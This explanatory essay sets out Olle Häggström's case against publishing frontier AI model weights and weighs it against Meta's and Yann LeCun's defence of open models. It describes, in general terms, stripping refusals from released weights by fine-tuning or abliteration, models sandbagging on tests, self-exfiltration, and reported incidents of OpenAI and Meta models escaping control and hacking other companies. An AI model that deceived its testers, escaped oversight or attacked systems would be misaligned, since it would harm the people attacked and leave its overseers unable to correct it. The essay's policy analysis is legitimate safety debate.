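# Olle Häggström's case against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

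## Who is Olle Häggström, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

Olle Häggström (born 1967) is a Swedish mathematician and professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Since the 2010s he has written and lectured on the dangers of advanced AI. He opposes publicly releasing the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without asking its maker. Meta and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are among those who defend publishing them. Häggström's opposition is part of his wider view that humanity may soon build machines it cannot control.

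### From probability theory to AI risk

Most of Häggström's research qualifications are in probability theory, according to his Chalmers University profile, *Olle Häggström*. The 1990s entries in his *List of publications* include many papers on percolation, the study of how connected paths form through a random medium, and on related models from statistical physics. On his newsletter's "About" page, Häggström writes that in mid-career he decided that "proving obscure theorems in probability theory" had been fun but no longer motivated him enough, and he went looking for the most crucial issues facing humanity.

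His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) surveys technologies that could transform society, including AI. In an accompanying post, *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies* (2016), he criticized the assumption that more scientific progress is always better, which he found among researchers and government ministries as much as among the general public. He has blogged since 2011, mostly in Swedish, at *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström maintains"). In November 2025 he added an English-language Substack newsletter about AI risk, which he introduced to his existing readers in *Crunch Time for Humanity* (2025).

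The newsletter's name reflects a change in when Häggström expected the decisive transition in AI. When he wrote the book, he thought it was probably decades away, and the subject seemed somewhat abstract to him. He writes in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that his estimates began to shrink around 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and accepted that he had to take seriously the possibility that the transition was years away rather than decades.

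Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, compared trends in computing with biological benchmarks such as the human brain and arrived at a median date three decades away. Forecasters now compare the newest models directly with people, and many of their estimates have dropped below ten years. He also remarks that timelines get shorter the closer one gets to San Francisco. The people nearest the work may know the most, or they may share one another's enthusiasm. One reason Häggström gives for trusting the short estimates, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), is that many independent researchers outside the companies now share them.

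His best-known public act of 2023 was signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale technological risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The institute lists Häggström among the prominent signatories, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its web page shows 31,810 signatures. In the letter's list of policies, only the request for systems "to track model leaks" comes close to the subject of weights.

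In *AI – a threat or reliable!* (2023), an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine GU Journal, Häggström said he had not hesitated to sign but that a pause was not enough. He wanted an international agreement banning this type of research indefinitely, under rules as strict as those on nuclear proliferation. He said AI with general human-level ability would most likely come within a decade, though it might take 20 or 30 years. Moa Johansson, a Chalmers colleague who works on data science and AI, disagreed in the same article. She said ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence and nobody could take for granted that a bigger neural network would develop superintelligence.

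These premises would explain why he considers release policy urgent. If dangerous AI were forty years off, lawmakers could watch what people do with published models and adjust the rules as they went. But if it may be only a few years off, a company about to publish a model cannot be sure that the model is still harmless, and it cannot take the weights back afterward. Häggström makes a similar argument about safety testing. Since no one knows in advance when the truly powerful models will arrive, he thinks the sane course is to assume that they are already here. He also does not expect legislation to keep up, and in 2023 he predicted that the EU's AI Act would be out of date before it took effect.

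### The argument for existential risk

Häggström sets out his general argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025). It rests on claims about what machines could do, how soon they could do it, and what they would be motivated to do.

Häggström's claim about ability is that someone could build a machine vastly superior to humans in the cognitive skills relevant to taking over the world. He bases it on two assumptions: that human brains, as products of imperfect evolution, are unlikely to be near the maximum possible intelligence, and that thinking is a form of information processing, which both silicon and living tissue can carry out. Critics often answer that language models merely multiply matrices or predict the next word. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he replies that the brain also consists of atoms that mindlessly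 move around and collide, yet it produces intelligence. This shows that simple parts can produce a mind, but not that today's methods will produce the machine he describes.

Häggström himself calls the question of timing "much more open to reasonable debate". His evidence comes largely from the evaluation group METR, whose researchers rank tasks by how long they take a human expert and then find the longest ones that AI models can complete. That length has grown exponentially, and it doubles so quickly that a few more years of the same trend would bring models able to do very long pieces of work. He adds the old idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds up the next once AI systems do most of the research on AI. By July 2026 he could point out that AI was writing a substantial share of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic had reported that the tipping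 point might be only a few years away. This weakens Johansson's 2023 objection but does not remove it. Häggström grants that every exponential curve eventually flattens, but he sees no strong reason to expect that soon.

The claim about motivation is conditional. Unless developers make sure that such a machine's goals agree with human values, the machine may come to have very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. The task of securing that agreement is called alignment, and Häggström holds that nobody has a convincing plan for it. His theoretical support consists of two theses:

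- **Orthogonality:** almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A brilliant machine could want nothing except more paperclips.
- **Instrumental convergence:** almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, because all of these help it to succeed. It may also have reason to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.

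Häggström supplements the theory with laboratory findings of models behaving deceptively despite their developers' efforts. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they conflate facts with values, because a machine can know exactly what humans consider wrong and still not care. He concedes that his claim about motivation is "not literally proven", but thinks it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish.

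Häggström gives two answers to the common objection that a language model cannot hurt anyone because it only produces text. Developers increasingly connect models to the internet and let them act there, and a persuasive machine could get people to do its work even if it had no robots.

Häggström sees a real risk of human extinction by the early 2030s or sooner, and he is impatient with critics who treat this as a prophecy. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), he compares his position to fire insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn. He sees three main ways to avoid extinction: technical progress stalls, alignment turns out to be easy, or people stop the race. He argues that those who oppose stopping the race are betting on a stall or on easy alignment, and that they should say how confident they are.

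The argument is hard to dismiss as a case that the danger is possible, because it needs only that none of its claims be very improbable. It does much less to establish how large the danger is. Häggström judges the current risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", but acknowledges that no reliable estimates exist for the release of a new model. He responds to this uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on developers, who he thinks should show before deployment that the risk is small.

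He also warns against judging releases one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, and each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The main example in this part of the paper is GPT-5, which OpenAI runs on servers under its control, but Häggström's list of further releases also includes new versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model family whose weights anyone can download. Whether the weights are public doesn't change the arithmetic, but it greatly affects what a company can do after something goes wrong.

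### One model, two releases

A language model consists of an architecture, meaning fixed rules for how information passes from layer to layer, and an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that designers set the rules in advance, while training produces the weights. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, typically by having it predict missing or following words. They then train it further on smaller and more specific sets of examples. This later stage, called fine-tuning, usually costs a small fraction of the original training.

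Developers also use fine-tuning to install many of their safeguards. For example, they train the model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. This tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, like the model's other learned behavior. Other safeguards are filters outside the model that check users' inputs and the model's outputs.

A company can offer a model of this kind through its own servers, so that users send requests and receive only the answers. The company can then log the traffic and close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack. Server access doesn't guarantee that safeguards will work, since users found ways around ChatGPT's within two weeks of its launch in 2022, but it lets the company retrain the model or tighten the filters for everyone at once. The company can also withdraw the model altogether, which is a safety measure but leaves users dependent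 on the company. Anthropic took its Fable 5 model offline for all customers in June 2026, after the US government decided to restrict it to American citizens. An opinion piece published by the Brussels university VUB presents this as a warning to Europe that one order from Washington can cut a continent off from the most advanced AI.

If the company publishes the weights instead, a user can download the file and run it on a laptop, a university cluster or a rented server, depending on the model's size. The company sees none of the user's requests and has no account to close. If it later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies will still work. Its outer filters work only if users choose to install them. The company trained in the refusals by fine-tuning, and users can remove them the same way, using examples in which the model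 complies. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, this takes little expertise or money, and thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models are already available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Removing a model's safeguards primarily creates a risk of misuse, in which people use the model for their own harmful ends. Häggström's existential argument is mainly about loss of control, in which the system itself pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The two dangers call for different evidence, since proving that users can remove a model's refusals does not prove that the model would ever act against humanity. In both cases, though, somebody has to be able to notice the problem and shut the model down, and a developer that publishes the weights loses that ability.

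### Open weights, open source and the range of release

Strictly speaking, "open source" means more than downloadable, though people often apply the term to any model they can download. Open-source software comes with permission to use, study, modify and share it, and with the human-readable code that makes study and modification practical. Weights alone are a poor substitute for that code, since nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a model learned or from which texts. Meta's Llama models, for example, come as weights with documentation and a licence, but without the training data. People disagree about whether open-source AI models must include that data. When the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting one for AI, a contributor to its forum objected in *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* that nobody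 could trust such models without being able to inspect their training data.

The distinction makes little difference to Häggström's concern. Publishing the data and the code gives researchers more to examine, but releasing the weights is enough for the developer to lose control of the model.

Developers can also choose something between secrecy and publication:

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer keeps | Example |
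| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No release | Its own staff | Full control | A model in internal testing |
| Staged access | Selected outsiders | Weights, monitoring, power to withdraw | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| General server access | Any customer | The same, over many more users | Anthropic's other Claude models |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Licence terms | Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama |
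| Full publication | Anyone, who can also study the training | Licence terms, if any | Models released with their training materials by EleutherAI and the Allen Institute |

A company can move from staged access to general access and back, but once it releases the weights, it cannot return to any step above open weights in the table. Mythos Preview is an example from the upper part of the table. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 and gave access only to a few trusted cybersecurity firms. According to Häggström, this was because the model had become so good at attacking computer systems that a general release could have caused widespread disruption.

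Developers largely decide for themselves where a model falls on this range. Transformer notes that no shared standards guide the choice to publish weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes replacing this case-by-case judgement with tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Häggström would not count even the top row of the table as safe. He points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that testers have to run a model to examine it, so if it is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are the first people exposed to it.

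## Why does Häggström think powerful models' weights should not be released?

The case against releasing weights set out below is a reconstruction from premises that Häggström defends in more general arguments about AI. His main essays of 2025 and 2026 are about whether anyone should build and deploy extremely capable AI at all. Open weights are not a separate topic in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, or in his two essays for the Swedish magazine *Opulens*. He also published a dozen newsletter posts between April and early July 2026, and none of their titles mentions open models.

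Those premises do not count against every open model. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Häggström writes that AI has enormous potential to benefit people if developers act responsibly under suitable regulation. The danger he describes comes from systems that may become able to challenge humanity for control. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the handset. Häggström's argument gives no reason to withhold such a model. But he does not specify in these essays how capable a model must be before publishing it becomes wrong, and his advice to assume that the truly dangerous models are already here makes that threshold hard to set. Anyone who follows the advice has to treat each new frontier model as too dangerous to publish until its developer shows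 otherwise.

The reconstructed argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful model could do grave harm, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control.
2. The developer's safeguards do not survive the release of the weights.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. Developers should therefore withhold the weights of such models.

Häggström's conclusion also depends on his rule that developers must show before deployment that the risk is small. The other three claims are not enough on their own, because people accept many permanent risks when the benefits are large enough. Under this rule, a company cannot defend releasing the weights by pointing out that nobody has demonstrated a catastrophe. Without it, the two sides have to weigh harms against benefits using probabilities that nobody knows.

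### Misuse

The misuse argument requires only that a model can do something very harmful and that somebody wants it done. The model does not need goals of its own. A perfectly obedient model would be the most useful kind to an attacker, so solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger, and might make it worse once the developer no longer chooses whom the model obeys.

Häggström's clearest example of a dangerous ability is hacking, which he illustrates with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Anthropic said that within weeks Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. The model was also far better than its predecessors at exploiting such vulnerabilities when a user told it to. The same skill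 helps people repair software, so Anthropic gave cybersecurity firms access to the model. A company can limit access in this way only while it controls who runs the model.

The claim that safeguards do not survive release has good support. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". People make an abliterated model by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face removed one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count measures how common the practice is, but not how capable the models are or how many people have used them in attacks.

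Engineers might eventually make this step of the argument false. The Centre for Future Generations describes tamper-resistant designs, which are meant to keep safeguards in place when users retrain a model, and "machine unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user, though the centre considers it too early to dismiss them. If one of them worked, a developer could publish a model that was good at biology but useless for making a weapon, and the misuse argument would be much weaker. Hacking ability would be harder to remove, because breaking into a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

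The misuse argument is also weaker if attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, because a company then prevents little harm by withholding its own.

### Loss of control

An argument from loss of control needs more premises, namely that the model pursues goals its makers did not intend, that it is capable enough to do serious damage, and that nobody can stop it. Most of Häggström's writing is about this danger, and since July 2026 he has been able to cite a real incident, in which OpenAI lost control of some of its own models and they hacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that OpenAI did not notice for several days and that law enforcement became involved.

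Häggström returned to the attack on Hugging Face in a Swedish blog post of November 2026, *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* ("Three answers to the question whether mathematicians are more inclined than others"). Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University had told *Svenska Dagbladet* that he put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get around safety measures, hide their intentions or act beyond human control. Häggström found this bizarre after the attack. He also objected to the logic, which he compared to concluding that a football team has no chance of winning on Monday because it hasn't shown that it can beat a stronger opponent.

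However, the incident does not clearly support keeping weights closed. OpenAI had not released the models when they attacked, so keeping a model in-house does not prevent a loss of control. But doing so leaves one organisation able, at least in principle, to shut the system down, which nobody can do once thousands of people are running copies.

Releasing a model's weights would also make it easier for a rogue system to get out of its developer's control. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for testing models before release. It lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, as a dangerous ability. A model with open weights does not need that ability, because its developer has already put it on other people's computers. Some of those people will connect it to the internet or train it to act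 more independently, and they may do so without any of a large company's monitoring.

Keeping weights closed helps most when a model is dangerous enough to need stopping but not yet able to defeat the people trying to stop it. A weak model cannot do much damage even if nobody supervises it, and a superintelligence like the one in Häggström's worst scenarios might escape from a company's servers anyway by deceiving or manipulating the staff. Häggström does not discuss how wide the range between them is. If AI systems begin to improve themselves as quickly as he fears, models may pass through it in months, and a ban on publishing weights would then protect people only briefly.

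Releasing weights could also undermine the remedy Häggström prefers, a halt to the race toward superintelligence. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, he argues that people can still choose not to create superintelligence because it does not yet exist. Governments could enforce that choice more easily against a few companies with enormous data centres than against everyone who had downloaded a nearly finished version, and each published frontier model gives more people a starting point. This is an inference from his position, but it may be the strongest reason for someone with his views to care about open weights in particular.

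### Discovering a danger too late

Häggström doubts that developers will catch dangerous models by testing them before release. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and users have kept finding new abilities in frontier models for many months after deployment. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Testers can therefore trust their results only if the model lacks the ability or the inclination to deceive them, which is part of what the tests are meant to establish.

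These objections apply to any release, but they are more serious when the weights are public. A developer keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows. According to Futurism, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, as "safe for general use". AI researchers complained that the safeguards had crippled it, and the company quickly adjusted its policy. Later that month it took the model offline entirely, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

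Häggström compares releasing a model under this kind of uncertainty to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before the test, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, ends with a call for further work. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, but it kept the weights private, so it could do that research while people used the model and act on the results. If it had released the weights, the research would have come too late to change the copies already in circulation.

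In July 2026 Häggström wrote that he would much rather people stopped AI development too early than too late. A technological optimist might want to stop at the last possible moment before development becomes unstoppable, but Häggström argues that nobody can identify that moment, so people will stop either before or after it. He was writing about AI development as a whole, but his reasoning fits the release of weights even better, because a company that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later but has no comparable way to correct the release of a dangerous one.

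Waiting to release a model's weights can also do harm, especially if the wait is long, and "too early" can mean a month or thirty years. Patients and researchers who go without a useful tool in the meantime do not get that time back. Waiting could also let the few companies that hold the best models gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Häggström lists the concentration of power among the problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Defenders of open models put that danger at the centre of their case, but he does not explain how to weigh it against the danger of wider access.

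### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* opens with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes you would decline, and he compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5.

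Häggström thinks three differences between the cases give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model. The possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater than in the taxi. And the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

The difference in stakes is the most doubtful of the three. Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, so refusing is easy. But a powerful model might speed up medical research, and Scott Aaronson accepts a 2% risk of extinction partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other catastrophes. If he is right, lives are at stake either way, and an ambulance at the same bridge is a better comparison than a taxi. The taxi example shows that even a small risk of disaster can be too high to accept, but whether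 it is too high for a particular model depends on what people would gain from that model.

The example is more persuasive on consent, and publishing weights makes a lack of consent harder to remedy. Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't fully apply, because giving every affected person a veto would block almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. If a company offers a model through its servers without that consent, a later government can still order it to stop. Once the company has published the weights, voters who object can ban further releases and punish misuse, but they cannot recall the model.

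The passenger in the taxi could also easily wait until the bridge comes down, so the example is a clearer argument for waiting than for never crossing.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A small calculation makes the difference between delay and a ban clearer. It is an illustration and not Häggström's own. Suppose that a developer is ready to publish a model's weights but could first spend some months testing it. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, *q* the chance that testing finds the ability if it exists, *H* the harm the developer avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of waiting, in the same units as *H*. The delay is worthwhile if

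*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 5. If *H* is 1,000, the expected benefit of the delay is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than *c*. If *H* is 100, the benefit is 1, and the developer should publish at once. The benefit equals *c* when *H* is 500.

Releasing weights is irreversible, which raises *H*. Suppose a model would do 1,000 units of harm if its weights were public, but only 100 if it ran on the company's servers, because the company would notice the trouble and shut it down. The developer should then delay publishing the weights, but it need not delay offering the model through its servers. This argument does not depend on open models being especially likely to be dangerous.

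The formula does not justify waiting forever. Each time the testers find nothing, the developer has reason to think the model a little safer, so the next round of testing is worth less. If every round has a fresh 50% chance of finding a danger that exists, the figures for *H* = 1,000 are:

| Round of testing | Chance of a dangerous ability beforehand | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
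| First | 2.00% | 10.0 | 5 |
| Second | 1.01% | 5.05 | 5 |
| Third | 0.51% | 2.54 | 5 |

Here the developer should test twice and then stop. At that point the remaining expected harm from release is about 5.1 units (0.51% of 1,000). A permanent ban would make sense only if the release were worth less than that to the world.

Häggström would probably dispute the inputs. If models can hide their abilities, *q* may be far below 0.5. At *q* = 0.01, the delay is worthwhile only if *H* is above 25,000, and the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result. His criticism of testing is therefore a poor argument for a short delay, but it supports his own position that developers should stop until they have something better than today's tests. He would also choose a higher *p* than most people. Häggström reports that *Svenska Dagbladet* asked roughly fifty researchers for the probability that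 AI causes human extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of control, before 2050. The answers varied widely, and the three highest came from mathematicians at Chalmers, including Häggström.

Häggström's case rests on his belief that the probability of human extinction is not tiny. Extinction would be worse than any delay, so it would make *H* enormous, but he doesn't think that settles the dispute. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and he thinks a figure like this deserves very serious weight. Still, he declines to forbid such a risk on that basis alone, because philosophers have never agreed on how to handle tiny probabilities of vast losses.

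### Was withholding Mythos enough?

Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of what it could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes Mythos as the company's most capable frontier model to date. Three days later, Häggström published a newsletter post entitled *Anthropic deems their new Claude to be too dangerous for public release*, and in the subtitle he questioned whether this meant that "we are out of the woods". Anthropic was deciding who could use the model through its servers, not whether to release its weights, but a model too dangerous for general server access is an even worse candidate for having its weights published.

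Häggström's other essays give reasons to doubt that withholding a model is enough. The developer's staff are still exposed to it, and the company keeps developing AI. In his July essay, he notes that Anthropic intends to continue development and rejects a unilateral pause because competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up.

Other developers can also reduce the benefit by publishing their models. Mozilla estimates that open models match the best closed ones after about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic then argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest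 in that conclusion because it sells a closed competitor, and its warning does not prove that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos. But the timing suggests that one company's restraint may give defenders only a few months to repair their software.

Häggström's answer to the problem of competitors is partly moral. In a 2023 webinar, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, he proposed that anyone who fears that their invention might kill everyone should not build it, even if a neighbour may be building the same thing. By this principle, a company should not publish the weights of a potentially catastrophic model even if a rival is about to do so. The principle applies well to loss of control, because one company's recklessness does not excuse another's, and Häggström says China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. It applies less well to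 misuse, because a government may tolerate the release of a hacking tool if it expects the victims to be mostly abroad.

Häggström does not expect moral appeals to be enough. He wants strict regulation, first in the United States and soon afterward through binding international agreements. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he describes a moratorium on the race to superintelligence that would last indefinitely or until developers could guarantee safety. Even then, he thinks developers should not proceed until the public has decided whether it wants to live with such machines.

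## What divides Häggström from Meta and Yann LeCun?

Häggström wants governments to stop the race toward superintelligence, while Yann LeCun wants them to support an open model that would outperform the best closed ones. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He believes that today's language models are nowhere near threatening humanity, and he worries much more that a few companies will control what everyone reads and hears. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, shares that worry but expects superintelligence within a few years. So Häggström disagrees with LeCun largely about what AI can do, and with Zuckerberg about who should have it.

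### Meta's changes of policy

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023. LeCun had proposed opening it and Zuckerberg agreed, according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. The Linux Foundation's *Are Open AI Models Safe?* describes how Meta at first shared the model only with people it had vetted, such as academics and government researchers. About a week later, in early March, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them.

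Meta dropped the vetting in July 2023. It published Llama 2 for anyone to use free in research or business, Fast Company Middle East reported. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was intended to compete with the best closed models. In an accompanying essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg predicted that open models would be safer than the alternatives and that governments would come to support them (quoted in LWN, 2024).

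In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Fortune (2025) reported this as a change from the year before, when he had written that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future".

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

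On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", in which he described superintelligence as a few years away, according to Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. He also announced that Meta would resume opening some of its models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios calls them the largest American open models. The timing was awkward because one of Meta's models had hacked another company days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

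Zuckerberg added a safeguard that his 2024 policy lacked. Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This moves toward Häggström's rule that a developer must show in advance that the risk is small. But a company's board would judge the evidence, whereas Häggström wants the public's consent.

### What Häggström has said about LeCun

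In his essay of 27 June 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström briefly criticises LeCun. He lists him with the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen as an "AI accelerationist", meaning someone who thinks the greatest threat to human flourishing is that excessive safety concerns and regulation will slow AI down. He says accelerationists tend to want companies to be free to race ahead. Häggström is criticising LeCun's attitude to risk and regulation here, and he doesn't mention LeCun's defence of open source.

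Häggström has said even less about Meta. In April 2023, a few weeks after the LLaMA leak, he published one blog post about a newspaper dispute over the proposed pause in AI training and another about whether language models are intelligent. He did not mention LLaMA in either. When he called for an end to the race in July 2026, he named Anthropic and OpenAI but not Meta.

Häggström has much more to say about the kind of scepticism that LeCun represents. OODA Loop's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* summarises an interview in which LeCun called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterous". He gave his current reasons in June 2026, in a keynote at UN Open Source Week that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that language models are "not very smart", and that they store an enormous amount of knowledge and repeat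 it at the right moment. In his view, they can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically, but self-improvement hardly applies anywhere else. He added that we have systems that pass the bar exam but no domestic robots, and that human-level intelligence will take much longer than two or three years.

*Are large language models intelligent?* (Häggström, 2023) responds to seven common arguments that language models are not intelligent, including the claims that they lack a model of the world and that their words have no connection to real things. Häggström was not replying to LeCun. He argues that each argument would also prove that humans are unintelligent. For example, people have no direct access to a chair either, only to signals from their eyes and hands. This reply works against the claim that language models cannot be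 intelligent in principle, but it has less force against LeCun's engineering forecast that the current approach will stall before it reaches human level.

Häggström gave a better answer to the point about robots in a lecture at Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"). He said an AI system would not need to be able to tie a shoelace before it was ready to take over the world. It would need to be good enough at the skills that matter for gaining power, and he thought language and software development might be the most important of these.

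LeCun therefore concedes a good deal by making an exception for coding. AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments, and a computer can check many of the results, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. If machines can improve themselves at coding, that alone may be enough to change the pace of AI development. LeCun could reply that the hard part of research is having the right idea, which no automatic test can recognise in advance. "A little bit" also seems too modest for mathematics. In May 2026 Häggström wrote in a post that AI was poised to reshape his own discipline "beyond recognition".

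### Do more users make a model safer?

LeCun argues that open models become safer because more people examine them, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Zuckerberg developed the argument in his 2024 essay. He distinguished intentional from unintentional harm and classed most catastrophic scenarios as unintentional. He expected open models to be safer against unintentional harm because outsiders can inspect them, as programmers have long done with open-source software. A developer has few testers of its own, and they work for a company that wants to release the product. Thousands of outsiders have no stake in the release, and with the weights they can study a model's internal activity or retrain it to see what its refusals conceal.

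The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large panel of experts prepared for governments, supports the factual premise that open weights make it easier for researchers to detect flaws. Häggström himself gives some evidence for this when he observes that users kept finding new abilities in frontier models for months after release.

The following reply is a reconstruction from Häggström's premises. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody can then fix it. When a programmer finds a security hole in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the hole endangers them. But when a model can help people attack others, the person with the unfixed copy may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep it.

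This reply does not apply to every flaw. If a model gives bad medical advice, its users want the corrected version as much as Linux users do, so wide scrutiny should help. LeCun and Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger for flaws that harm the user than for flaws that endanger other people.

A developer might seek outside scrutiny by sharing the weights with selected researchers first. Meta tried this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked in about a week. A developer could instead invite researchers to work on its own computers. This would make a leak less likely, but far fewer people could take part, and the developer would choose them.

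### Can good AI keep bad AI in check?

In a post on Hugging Face, a supporter summarises another of LeCun's ideas as "the good AI's can protect us from the bad AI's". On this view, criminals will have AI, but so will banks, hospitals and police forces, which outnumber the criminals. Zuckerberg's 2024 version emphasised computing power. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can run far more copies than a small group of criminals can.

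This can work even when attack is easier than defence. If stopping an attack takes ten times as much computing power as launching one, defenders with a hundred times the attackers' computing power can still stop every attack. Their advantage disappears if something other than computing power limits them. An AI system might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

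It also matters how much damage one successful attack does. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 independent attempts. These figures are only an illustration:

| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

Stopping 99.9% of attacks would be very good if they were attempts at bank fraud, because a bank can absorb a loss. The same defence will probably fail if each successful attack starts a pandemic. Publishing weights may also increase the number of attempts, because no company can cut off an attacker's access to the model. "Good AI checks bad AI" is therefore a reasonable policy only for harms that society can survive and learn from.

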